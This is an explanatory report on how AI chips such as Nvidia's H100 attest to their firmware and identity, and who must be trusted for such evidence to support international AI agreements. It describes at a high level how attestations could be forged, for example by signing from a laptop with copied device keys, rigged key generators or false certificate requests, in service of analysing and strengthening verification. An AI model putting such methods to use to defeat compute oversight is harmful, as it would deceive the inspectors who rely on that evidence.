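# Roots of trust in AI chip attestation and who must ultimately be trusted

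## What chip attestation is and what it rests on

In attestation, a computing device signs a statement about its identity, firmware and settings so that a remote party can decide how far to rely on it. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls hardware. Chip companies built attestation into AI chips mainly for cloud customers, who want to check a rented machine before sending it private data. Researchers who study international agreements on AI have also proposed using it as evidence that a state is complying with an agreement.

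Suppose two rival states agree to limit the training of large AI models. One, the inspecting state, receives a message from a chip in a data centre that the other, the operating state, controls. The message identifies the chip, lists the firmware it is running and carries a valid digital signature. Both governments approved that firmware in advance because it logs what the chip computes.

The message counts as evidence only if several conditions all hold, since a cheat needs only one to fail. The signing key must exist only inside a genuine chip, and the company that certified the key must have been honest and careful. The code that recorded which firmware was running must have done so correctly, and the firmware must do what its developers described. The message must also be recent and come from the chip in question, since the operating state could otherwise use one compliant chip to produce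 the messages for all the others.

Even a sound attestation message covers only one chip, which the inspecting state already knows about. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish checking declared computation from searching for undeclared computation, and attestation bears directly only on checking what was declared. They list the security features built into AI chips as one of six possible layers of verification, and name "untrusted suppliers" among that layer's severe problems. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort.

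### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the file changes the number, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same number. The hash therefore serves as a fingerprint of the file. When a device hashes its firmware or settings as it starts and records the result, the recorded hash is called a measurement.

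Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone may have the public key, which is used to check the signatures. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed that exact message. It does not show who the holder is, whether another copy of the key exists, or whether the message is true.

A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device or organisation. The body that signs it is called a certificate authority. A higher authority may certify that authority's own key, which forms a chain. The chain ends in a root certificate, which the highest authority signs with its own key. No higher authority can confirm the root key, so anyone who checks the chain must have obtained that key in some other way and decided to accept it.

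An old message could still pass all of these checks. To prevent this, the checking party first sends an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and the chip includes it in what it signs. A matching nonce proves the signing happened after the request. But Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that the values inside the message may be much older than the signature. For example, a chip can sign a measurement it took when it last started, perhaps weeks ago.

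### Secure boot and measured boot

A chip starts by running a small program fixed in its circuitry, which loads a larger program, which loads the next. Two techniques protect this sequence in different ways.

Under secure boot, each stage checks a signature on the next stage and refuses to run code that the chipmaker has not approved. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) found that a dedicated security processor in Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that data centres use for AI, checks Nvidia's signatures on further firmware images before launching them.

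Measured boot records what ran and leaves the judgement to whoever reads the record. Osborn and Challener (2013) describe how it works with a Trusted Platform Module, a small security component found in many computers. Each piece of code hashes the next piece before running it, and adds the hash to a protected register. The code cannot simply overwrite the register. If R is the present value, m the new measurement and H the hash function, the register takes the value

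R′ = H(R ‖ m)

where ‖ means that the two numbers are joined end to end. Now let an attacker alter the second program in the sequence. By the time the altered program runs, the first has already hashed it and mixed the result into the register. The altered program can add further entries, but it has no practical way back to the value that the approved sequence would have produced. Only a restart clears the register, and a restart begins the recording again.

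The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the module, explained in its *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007) that a machine may enter any state, including an insecure one, but must not be able to misreport which state it was in. Accurate reporting matters more to an inspecting government than secure boot does, because secure boot enforces the chipmaker's choice of firmware, whereas a measurement lets an outsider check the firmware against a different list, such as one that two governments have negotiated. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) explains that the H100 has both secure boot and attestation.

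Some code, however, has to take the first measurement, and no earlier code exists to measure it.

### Who does what in an attestation

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, an architecture that Birkholz and colleagues wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The task force published it as an informational document, not a formal standard. The architecture separates roles that casual accounts treat as one.

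| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | Commercial Nvidia GPU | Treaty case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed evidence | The GPU, with its host machine | A chip in the operating state's data centre |
| Endorser | Vouches that the device can produce reliable evidence | Nvidia | The chipmaker, unless the states find a substitute |
| Reference value provider | Publishes the measurements that approved firmware should give | Nvidia | The chipmaker, or a body that both states accept |
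| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values and applies a policy | Nvidia's cloud service, or software on the customer's machine | For the states to negotiate |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | A customer with data to protect | The inspecting state |

Nvidia appears in most rows of the third column. In *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, which covers its networking products, the company describes itself as both endorser and reference value provider, using RFC 9334's terms. It fills both roles for its GPUs too. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the GPU signs its report with an attestation key, a key unique to the device certifies the attestation key, and a chain of Nvidia certificates certifies the device. The verifier then uses one Nvidia service to check that the certificates are still valid and fetches the reference values from another.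 NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* says the report can be compared with these values in the company's cloud or on a local machine. For a server with an Intel processor, Intel describes two independent verifiers, one from each company, with Nvidia's checking the GPU.

A customer may find this convenient because one supplier is responsible for everything. For an inspecting state, it means that far fewer than five independent parties fill the five roles. If the state does the comparison on its own computer, it runs the verifier itself, but the endorsement and the reference values still come from the chipmaker.

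As an alternative to relying on an endorser, RFC 9334 allows a verifier to store the public key of a particular device and accept that device directly. This also limits trust to a single chip instead of everything the manufacturer made. But someone has to justify adding the key, and under RFC 9334 they can do so by asking an endorser at the time or by carrying out a security analysis of that device. A state that distrusts the chipmaker can use only the second method.

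### What "trusted" means in "root of trust"

The code that takes the first measurement is a root of trust. The Trusted Computing Group defined roots of trust in 2007 as "components that must be trusted because misbehavior might not be detected". The later international standard for the group's module uses the firmer wording "cannot be detected", according to the *root of trust* entry in AKIT, an Estonian information security glossary. The *roots of trust* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, includes the definition "a starting point that is implicitly trusted".

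These definitions all describe a root of trust as a component that the rest of the system depends on, and none requires that anyone has found it to be good. If the root fails, everything built on it fails too, and the evidence the system produces does not show the failure. Suppose the first program in a chip contained a hidden instruction to record the approved measurement whenever it encountered a particular piece of forbidden firmware. The register would hold the right value, the signature would be valid, and a verifier working perfectly would accept the result.

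In ordinary usage, "trusted" easily shifts from meaning that others depend on a component to meaning that the component is dependable. The Trusted Computing Group's public explainer, *What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?*, describes a root of trust as a source "that can be relied upon". Under a second definition in the NIST entry, roots of trust must be secure by design because they are inherently trusted. This sets out what designers owe their users but provides no way to tell whether they delivered it. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice one party makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system that may or may not justify that choice. In their account, someone usually has to vouch for roots of trust because no evidence about them exists.

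Outsiders may be able to see misbehaviour that the system cannot detect. The 2007 overview lists technical evaluation by competent experts among the expected sources of confidence in roots of trust. Engineers can read a design, watch a factory or examine a chip under a microscope. This work is not part of an attestation, and its value to a rival state depends on whose experts did it and what the chipmaker let them see.

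### Who might be cheating

How much an attestation is worth depends on whom the inspecting state suspects, and the possibilities come down to three.

Even when the chips are genuine and the chipmaker is honest, the operating state that owns them may try to run forbidden firmware while sending acceptable attestations. It might load altered firmware, replay old messages, pass the inspecting state's requests to a compliant chip elsewhere, or open a chip's package and extract the key.

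The chipmaker could cheat by keeping copies of the keys in the chips it sells, certifying keys that belong to no chip, or publishing reference values for firmware with a hidden function. In this case, the victim may be the chip's owner. Chinese regulators raised this suspicion with Nvidia in 2025.

A state may also have legal or covert power over both the data centre operator and the chipmaker, in which case it doesn't need to break any security. The operator can run what it likes, and the chipmaker can supply a key and certificate to sign whatever message the agreement requires.

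Commercial attestation addresses only the first of these dangers because its typical customer rents a machine in someone else's data centre and worries about whoever runs it. By using the chip at all, that customer has already accepted the chipmaker. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), an industry document, sets the goal of making it uneconomic for a machine's owner or operator to reach the data inside a trusted execution environment, a region of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from that owner. The design follows from this goal and ultimately relies on the manufacturer, the party that the second and third dangers put in doubt. On Nvidia's recent Blackwell GPUs, for example, the signed measurement chains "to the manufacturer's root of trust" (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*,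 2026).

Chip attestation is meant to withstand a hostile owner, but its security assumptions exclude some attacks that a state could carry out. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for Nvidia's GPUs, the adversary may control the host's operating system, tamper with traffic between processor and GPU, load different firmware onto the GPU or remove it from the machine. The model excludes opening the chip's package to probe the wiring inside, because this is difficult and will probably destroy the chip. That exclusion is reasonable for a dishonest cloud company, but a state with a semiconductor laboratory and ten thousand chips could sacrifice some of them. Even for ordinary commercial use, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI considers confidential computing, the family of techniques to which these GPU features belong, not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts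 targeted, active attacks.

The same threat model excludes attacks on availability, since whoever controls a machine can always switch it off. This exclusion would matter less in a treaty. Baker and colleagues note that states could presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, so a chip's failure to respond would call for an explanation.

Configuration alone cannot extend the commercial designs to cover the remaining dangers. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) finds that physical attacks and tampering in the manufacturer's supply chain are unlikely to be added to the threat model, because that would take new designs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that treaty hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as international nuclear inspections do, and need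 not make it impossible. This easier standard is useful where the owner is the suspect, because a broken seal shows interference after delivery, but it does not help against a flaw that was in the chip before it was sealed.

The main danger depends on who is inspecting the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain concentrated in a few companies and located mostly in countries allied with the United States, with Nvidia designing the chips and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC fabricating them. An American inspector reading an attestation from an Nvidia chip in China would worry mainly about the chip's owner. A Chinese inspector reading the same attestation from the same model of chip in Texas could reasonably give it almost no weight, because the owner and the chipmaker would be under the same government.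 A Chinese-designed chip would reverse the two inspectors' positions.

For each root of trust, an inspecting state has to ask who could subvert it unseen, what the state could test with its own people and equipment, and what it would still have to take on faith. In the opening case, the chipmaker writes and signs the firmware and could hide a function in it. Given a copy of the firmware, the inspecting state could compute the hash itself and compare it with the measurement in the message. If the chip took and reported the measurement correctly, a match would show that the chip's firmware is the same file. The state would still not know what the file does, including whether it contains a hidden function.

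## How an Nvidia AI chip proves what it is

The most detailed outside account of how an AI chip attests is probably a study of Nvidia's H100 by Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They presented it in 2026 at MLSys, a machine learning systems conference. Nvidia keeps nearly all the firmware involved secret, so they worked from outside the chip. They added logging to the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver, the host software that operates the GPU. They also intercepted the certificates and signed reports the GPU sent, and compared what they saw with Nvidia's patents and talks.

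In this set-up, one H100 served a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the server's AMD processor encrypts so that the server's operator can't read it. The driver and the verifier both ran inside the virtual machine. Under a treaty, the verifier might run elsewhere, but the steps inside the chip would be the same.

### From the fuses to running firmware

The trace starts in the factory, where Nvidia burns a private key, called the device key, into each H100's fuses, a kind of memory that can be written only once. According to the Nvidia white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the company keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacturing.

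When the GPU receives power, it goes through secure boot, with several small processors on the chip starting in turn:

1. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts from a program in read-only memory, which checks the FSP's own firmware.
2. The driver tells the FSP where in the host's memory to find the next piece of firmware, and sends a hash, a public key and a signature for it.
3. The FSP copies that firmware onto the chip, checks the signature and lets the firmware run on the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the rest of the GPU.
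4. This first GSP firmware copies a larger program into GPU memory, checks it and starts it.
5. The GSP then starts SEC2, a security processor that handles encrypted traffic and, by some accounts, attestation.

The GSP's firmware therefore comes from a computer that the operating state controls, and only the signature check prevents that state from altering it. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the message in step 2 but does not explain how the FSP checks that the public key is Nvidia's. The chip must hold some fixed record to compare the key with, because otherwise an attacker could sign altered firmware with a new key and send both.

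A valid signature shows that Nvidia approved the firmware at some point. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, points out that signed firmware may still have flaws or may no longer have Nvidia's approval. The host's operator can also change the GPU's security settings, so a verifier needs the attestation report as well.

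Some boards also carry a security chip outside the GPU, Microchip's CEC1736, which Nvidia calls an external root of trust. An Nvidia engineer explained its role in a 2024 thread on the company's developer forum. The chip controls the flash memory that stores firmware on the board. It starts first and authenticates the FSP's firmware, then the FSP's read-only program authenticates it again, so forged FSP firmware would have to pass both checks.

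The second chip still relies on Nvidia as the authority. Nvidia states in its networking equipment documentation that all its external root-of-trust chips carry certificates that lead to an Nvidia root, and that it does not support attestation certificates from anyone else.

### Deriving the attestation key

The H100 signs attestation reports with a second key pair, the attestation key, rather than with its device key. At each full reset, it derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The same secret and firmware always give the same key.

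This follows the pattern of an industry standard called DICE, short for Device Identifier Composition Engine. In the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), the engine is the part of the device that runs before any measured code. After a reset, only the engine can read the device's secret. It hashes the first piece of code that will run, combines the hash with the secret, blocks further access to the secret and passes the combined value to that code. The standard offers two formulas for the combined value C:

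C = H(S ‖ H(F))  or  C = HMAC(S, H(F))

S is the device's secret, F is the first measured code, and H and ‖ mean the same as in the measured-boot formula. HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key, and it protects S better than the plain hash does. The manufacturer chooses whether to use the plain hash or HMAC. Nertney's white paper does not give the H100's formula.

A toy example shows how a change in the firmware affects the key. Suppose the secret is 37 and the firmware is three bytes long.

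| Step | Approved firmware | One byte changed |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware bytes | 12, 7, 30 | 12, **8**, 30 |
| Toy hash: first byte + 2 × second + 3 × third, keeping the last two digits | 16 | 18 |
| Private attestation key: 37 × hash, keeping the last two digits | 92 | 66 |
| Public attestation key: 2 to the power of the private key, keeping the remainder after division by 101 | 58 | 13 |

Anyone could work backwards through this arithmetic to the secret. Real hash functions make that infeasible, but the key depends on the firmware in the same way. The altered firmware holds private key 66, and its signatures will not match public key 58, so it cannot sign reports under the approved firmware's key.

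The H100's device key certifies whichever attestation key the chip has derived, so if changed firmware managed to start, it would have a new key with a valid certificate. A verifier that had stored the old public key would notice the change, but any other verifier would have to check the measurements in the report. Nvidia's BlueField-3, a processor for network traffic, makes the change visible earlier. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the certificates that BlueField-3 creates as it starts contain hashes of its firmware.

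DICE also requires users to trust the chipmaker. The engine is a root of trust, so nothing measures it, yet the standard allows a manufacturer to update it after sale. Such an update normally leaves C unchanged, so the Trusted Computing Group says that users must trust the update process. The standard also allows the manufacturer to know the secret. With the secret and a copy of the firmware, the manufacturer could compute C on an ordinary computer, derive the attestation key and sign reports without the chip.

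### The five certificates

Before reading a report, the verifier must confirm that the attestation key belongs to a genuine H100. Gu and colleagues found a chain of five certificates, in which each key signs the certificate above it in the table.

| Certificate | Who holds the matching private key | Where the verifier gets the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU, which derives the key again at each full reset | The GPU |
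| Device identity | The GPU, in its fuses | The GPU |
| Provisioner | Nvidia's provisioner authority, which certifies individual chips | The driver |
| Model | Nvidia | The driver |
| Root | Nvidia, which uses the key to sign the root's own certificate | The driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |

The verifier starts at the device identity certificate and works towards the root, checking each signature and asking an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

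In the substitution in the last row, the verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and checks the chain against one it already holds. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the driver could create a new root key and use it to certify a false model authority, which would certify a false provisioner, and so on down to a false GPU. Every signature in that chain would be correct, and a verifier that took the root certificate from the driver would accept it, because a root certificate is signed only with its own key.

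An inspecting state would need to do the same, with a copy of the root that the operating state could not have tampered with. That would protect it from a forged chain, but not from false certificates issued by Nvidia.

### The signed report

The verifier sends a nonce of at least 128 bits, and the GPU returns a signed report that includes it. The report uses a message format from SPDM, an industry standard for communication between computers and the devices inside them. It contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of part of the firmware or configuration. It also contains a block of data that identifies the versions of the driver and of the firmware stored on the board.

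The verifier uses these version numbers to download the matching files of reference values from Nvidia. These files have their own certificate chain, and the verifier again supplies the root certificate itself. If any measurement differs from its reference value, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. If all the measurements match, the user can switch the GPU to "ready" and start work.

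The word "driver" in this process is misleading, because the measurements do not cover the part of the driver that runs on the host. In another forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that the GPU still passed attestation after they compiled and loaded a modified Nvidia driver. A reply explained that the measurements cover the GPU's fuses, the firmware on the board and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU.

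But the host's driver requests the report and sets up the encrypted connection to the GPU. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, a guide for customers who rent Nvidia GPUs, describes an official driver as the root of trust for GPU attestation. It advises customers to turn on secure boot so that the virtual machine loads only signed drivers. To prove to someone else which driver is running, the virtual machine needs an attestation from the server's main processor, which adds AMD or Intel to the chain of trust. An agreement that relied on logging what a chip computes would have to specify where the logging code runs, because the GPU's report would cover code in the GPU's firmware but not in the host's driver.

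The attestation report also describes the GPU only up to the moment the GPU signs it. Gu and colleagues examined the traffic between the driver and the GPU after attestation and decoded 1,588 types of command. The driver encrypted the contents of the commands but left most of the accompanying queue data readable and open to change. Someone who controls the host could alter that data to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers judged that this might partly undermine the integrity of the computation. They reported all their findings to Nvidia.

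### What the closed firmware hides

The study could record what entered and left the GPU but could not observe the firmware running inside it. Its account of how the H100 derives the attestation key therefore relies partly on Nvidia's descriptions, which conflict on a basic point.

Nvidia has named three different processors as the one that performs attestation. In a talk at its 2023 developer conference, it assigned the task to the FSP. In its patents, SEC2 performs attestation and is the only component that can read the device key. In the 2024 forum thread, the engineer said that part of the GSP's firmware signs the message. Gu and colleagues listed attestation under SEC2 in their MLSys slides, but in their paper they say the exact details are unclear and suggest that Nvidia moved functions between processors as the design developed.

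They add that the choice between the FSP and SEC2 doesn't affect security, since both are inside the boundary that users already trust. That is correct for a customer who accepts the whole chip. But a state that wanted to examine the circuit holding the device key, or read the code that uses the key, would first need to know which processor to look at.

The order in which the processors start is also partly hidden. The claim that the GSP starts SEC2 comes from the forum thread, and the handover happens inside the chip, where the researchers could not see it. For Blackwell, the generation of GPUs after the H100's, the Linux kernel documentation describes a secure boot that does not involve SEC2. Gu and colleagues found signs in Nvidia's driver that SEC2 can also start the GSP on Blackwell.

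Another gap concerns the GPU's control registers, small storage locations through which a host computer configures the chip and reads its status. The H100 is supposed to hide most of them from the host when confidential computing is on. To test this, the researchers read the whole 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential computing on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned other values. Nvidia has not published what most registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether those 1,042 were harmless, and asked the company to explain them.

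Nvidia's usual customers can do without these details. When a developer asked on Nvidia's forum how SEC2 and the GPU's copying hardware worked, the reply in *About CE and SEC2* was that Nvidia does "not document these further". An inspecting state would probably have to make access to this information a condition of the agreement.

### Newer Nvidia equipment and other chipmakers

Nvidia has published more about who holds the signing keys for some newer equipment. Its documentation for switch trays, the units that connect GPUs within a rack, describes a four-level chain. Nvidia keeps the root key in a central internal service and the second-level key at its headquarters. The third level belongs to the facilities that provision the equipment. Each manufacturing facility has its own certificate authority, which directly certifies the devices made there. The fourth level is the attestation key,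 stored in a Trusted Platform Module inside the tray. A different company makes the module and certifies another key that proves which module it is.

For one recent model of switch tray, Nvidia lists one root certificate, one second-level certificate and four third-level certificates, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17. If these numbers correspond to facilities, a dishonest insider at any one of them might be able to certify a nonexistent device without access to the keys at headquarters. The H100 has a different chain, in which the provisioner certificate occupies a similar position. Gu and colleagues do not report where Nvidia keeps the provisioner's key.

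AMD's public material is less detailed but suggests a similar design. AMD's brochure for its MI350 series of AI chips lists secure boot and "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation". AMD's *SPDM Attestation* gives technical details for a different product, the MA35D accelerator card, which reports its measurements through SPDM and has a published format for reference values. If the MI350 works like the MA35D, a verifier could check it in much the same way as an Nvidia chip, but would need AMD's root certificate and reference values.

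Google and Huawei also design AI chips, the TPU and Ascend lines. Google has published a general specification, *Open Profile for DICE*, which forbids software that can change from ever accessing the device's secret, but it does not describe how TPUs attest. There seems to be no outside study of TPUs or Ascend chips comparable to the one of the H100. This gap matters most for an American inspector, who would have the strongest reason to distrust a Huawei chip but much less evidence for judging its attestations than with an H100.

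### Everyone the trace relied on

Accepting a single H100 report means relying on all of the following:

- **Nvidia's chip and firmware designers**, for read-only code, security processors and firmware that measure and report correctly.
- **Whoever provisions the chips**, for putting a different key in each one and destroying every copy.
- **The holders of Nvidia's root, model and provisioner keys**, for certifying only genuine chips and keeping those keys from thieves.
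- **The Nvidia staff who publish reference values and revocations**, for approving only firmware that does what the company describes.
- **TSMC**, for fabricating the design without changes.
- **Microchip**, on boards with the external root-of-trust chip.
- **AMD or Intel**, for the processor that protects the virtual machine and attests to the driver inside it.
- **The authors of the verifier software**, and whoever supplied its copies of the root certificates. Nvidia wrote the verifier that it distributes.
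- **The makers of the design tools and compilers** that all these companies used.
- **The data centre's operator**, for one thing only: not opening the chip's package to extract the key.

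## Who creates the secret key inside each chip

Whoever provisions a chip decides where its device key, a large random number, comes from. Factory equipment can generate the key and write it into the chip, or a circuit on the chip can generate it and export only the matching public key. Some chips use a physically unclonable function to derive the key from tiny manufacturing variations.

The choice matters because a valid signature proves only that the signer had the key. Suppose an operating state has copies of the device keys in 1,000 chips that it has declared. It could load forbidden firmware onto those chips and use a laptop to answer the inspecting state's requests. For each request, the laptop would create an attestation key, certify it with the copied device key, and use it to sign the new nonce and the approved measurements. The certificates would be genuine and the nonce would match.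 The verifier could not detect the same key being used in two places, because the real chips would not send any responses.

### Writing a key into the chip

In key injection, the random number comes from a hardware security module, a hardened computer that generates and guards keys. Test equipment on the production line then writes the number into the chip's fuses. Because the number exists outside the chip, at least briefly, the module's administrators or anyone who controls the test equipment or the network in between could keep a copy. A rigged random number generator in the module would also let its designer recalculate every key it had ever produced.

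An outsider cannot tell whether any of this happened, because copying a number leaves no mark on the chip. Inspectors could examine the security module and watch the production line, but they would learn nothing about chips made before they arrived.

Nvidia says it destroys all other copies of each H100 device key, which implies that other copies exist for a time. For its GB200 switch system, Nvidia says that only the attesting devices hold their identity keys. Both statements may well be true, but an attestation can't confirm either. In the switch trays, Nvidia derives the attestation key from a secret inside the Trusted Platform Module, so an inspecting state would also have to ask how the module's maker created that secret.

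### Generating a key on the chip

Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into a larger chip, supports both methods. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-source hardware group that maintains the design, describes on-chip generation in version 2.0 as follows:

1. While the chip is in its manufacturing state, factory equipment sets a bit that requests a new secret.
2. When the chip powers up, Caliptra's read-only program confirms the manufacturing state and reads 512 random bits from a generator on the chip.
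3. The program writes those bits to an address that the company building the larger chip has fixed in advance.
4. The program signals that it has finished, and the factory equipment starts the process that burns the bits into fuses.

Caliptra later derives a key pair from this secret and produces a certificate request containing the public key, which a certificate authority at the factory signs. No person or outside machine needs access to the secret.

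The designer of the larger chip could still get a copy. It chooses what sits at the address in step 3, so it could add a circuit that records the number. It could also replace the random number generator with one that encrypts 1, 2, 3 and so on under a key that only the designer knows. Its output would pass any practical statistical test, but the designer could reproduce all of it.

Outsiders sometimes catch accidental flaws. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec et al., 2017) showed that Infineon security chips had been generating weak RSA keys, and that the weakness could be detected from the public keys alone. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. Keys deliberately generated from an encrypted counter would show no such sign of weakness.

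A factory can also cheat without learning the secret. CHIPS Alliance warns that someone between the chip and the certificate authority could submit their own certificate request, and the authority would certify a key that no chip holds. Caliptra 2.0 protects the integrity of these requests, which version 1.0 did not do by itself. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* says the authority should keep its signing key in a hardware security module on an isolated manufacturing network.

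When a factory injects the secret instead, CHIPS Alliance tells chipmakers to consider whether the equipment could write the same secret into several devices. Caliptra treats the value in the fuses as encrypted and decrypts it with a key built into the circuit design. A thief who has only the fuse value therefore can't recover the secret, but a class of chips shares the decryption key, and the chip's designer may know it.

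### Secrets taken from Gemalto and RSA

In February 2015 The Intercept reported that British and American intelligence agencies had broken into the network of Gemalto, then the world's largest maker of SIM cards. The report drew on 2010 documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. Each SIM card holds a secret key, and the mobile operator keeps a copy so that it can recognise the phone and encrypt its traffic. Gemalto wrote the keys into the cards and sent the operators files containing the copies. According to the documents, the agencies collected keys in bulk by intercepting such files on their way from card makers to operators. An agency with a phone's key could record that phone's encrypted calls over the air and decrypt them without the operator's help or knowledge.

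Gemalto replied six days later that the two agencies had probably carried out an operation against it, but that the intruders had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. It said it was already using a secure transfer system with most customers by 2010, and that any stolen keys would have exposed only second-generation (2G) calls. It also said it had never sold cards to four of the twelve operators named in the documents, including a Somali carrier that had reportedly lost 300,000 keys.

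Six days is a short time to rule out a theft by two intelligence agencies some five years earlier. Even if Gemalto was right on every point, its reply is not very reassuring about the industry, because if the Somali keys were not Gemalto's, the agencies had taken them from another supplier or from the carrier.

The theft from RSA, an American security company, shows more directly how someone with a stolen secret can impersonate a device. RSA's SecurID tokens display a login code that changes every minute. Each token calculates the code from the time and a secret seed, and a server with the same seed checks it. In March 2011 RSA disclosed that intruders had taken information related to SecurID, without saying exactly what. In June it confirmed that attackers had used the information against the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, which said it had stopped them. RSA also offered many customers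 replacement tokens. Former RSA employees told Wired in 2021 that the intruders had copied seeds from a company server.

Anyone with a seed could calculate that token's codes in software. To log in, they would also have needed to know whose token it was and, usually, the user's PIN. An attestation has no PIN, so a stolen device key would be enough to forge one.

SIM cards and SecurID tokens need a second copy of each secret because the verifier uses the same secret as the device. An AI chip's verifier needs only the public key, so verification doesn't require a second copy of the private key, but key injection still creates one.

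### Adding the owner's own randomness

Caliptra's designers assumed that some factory secrets would leak. Their remedy is to let a chip's owner add a second secret, which they call field entropy, after delivery. CHIPS Alliance describes a process that works like this:

1. The owner connects the new chip in a controlled setting and instructs it to burn field entropy into spare fuses. CHIPS Alliance allots 256 bits for this.
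2. After a reset, the chip derives a new key pair from the factory secret and the field entropy together.
3. The chip uses its factory identity to sign a certificate for the new public key.
4. The owner checks that certificate, makes sure by some other means that the key came from the chip on the bench, and registers the key. The owner can also certify it with a certificate authority of its own.
5. From then on, the owner accepts only keys that lead back to the registered one, even if the factory identity vouches for others.

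The extra check in step 4 is essential because a thief with the factory secret could sign a certificate for a false key. Field entropy helps against some leaks and not others:

| What goes wrong | Does field entropy help? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the factory secret and tries to use it after the owner has registered the chip | Yes | The thief lacks the field entropy |
| The thief intercepts the registration itself | Only if the owner detects the interception | The owner might register the thief's key |
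| Someone reads the fuses later, for example while the chip is away for repair | No | The thief gets both secrets |
| The chip's circuitry exposes its keys | No | The same circuitry handles the new key |

The first three rows follow the CHIPS Alliance threat analysis, and the last follows from how the chip works. The fuses also limit how often an owner can do this, because each can be written only once. A second-hand buyer may find none left. No one can revoke the new certificate individually, so the owner has to keep a list of the keys it accepts.

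Field entropy protects an owner from the factory, but it doesn't help a treaty inspector who suspects the two of working together. Under a treaty, the owner is the state operating the chips. If that state chose the field entropy and a cooperative chipmaker gave it the factory secret, the state could calculate the new private key and use it on a laptop.

### How OpenTitan changes owners

OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, has the chip generate the owner's secret. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the current owner first erases its secrets and sends the chip a signed command to unlock. The new owner creates several key pairs for approving software and future transfers, and the previous owner or the company that made the chip signs the public keys. The chip checks that signature, generates a random owner secret and stores the new owner's public keys. It then restarts with the new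 owner's software and, if the software's signature is valid, disables the previous owner's keys and locks.

OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* gives the derivation, which in simplified form is

K_owner = KDF(K_creator, R ‖ B)

The owner's attestation identity comes from an owner key. A one-way function derives that key from a creator key, a random owner secret and a value tied to the approved software. The creator key comes mainly from secrets that the chip's maker provisioned. A maker that had kept every factory secret would still lack the owner secret.

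The owner never learns R either, so a dishonest operating state could not simply write it down. It could try to escape a registered identity by transferring ownership of the chip to itself, but the chip would then generate a new R and attest under a different key, which the inspecting state would notice. OpenTitan keeps R in rewritable flash memory, so ownership can change many times.

However, the chip maker signs the program that generates R, so a dishonest maker could sign a version that generates predictable values. The maker also partly controls who can own the chip. It can't unlock a chip that has a current owner, but once a chip is unlocked, a new owner needs a signature from either the maker or the previous owner.

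### Which AI chips offer this

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have publicly named an AI accelerator that ships with Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance lists commitments to use it in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server chips, but does not say which models. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, reports "broad adoption" but also names no chips. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) includes Caliptra among the building blocks of Microsoft's cloud, but the component it describes as going into all new servers in 2025 is a different one that guards encryption keys.

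When AMD (2026) launched its MI400 series of AI chips in July, it mentioned secure boot and "hardware-based protections" but not Caliptra. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* says that the MI455X, a model in that series, has a silicon root of trust and supports SPDM. Neither description includes a way for owners to add a secret. Axiado names a product with Caliptra 1.0, but that chip helps control servers and does not run AI models.

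Some accelerators may contain Caliptra without any announcement. Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness* explains that manufacturers must pass a trademark audit before they can claim to use it.

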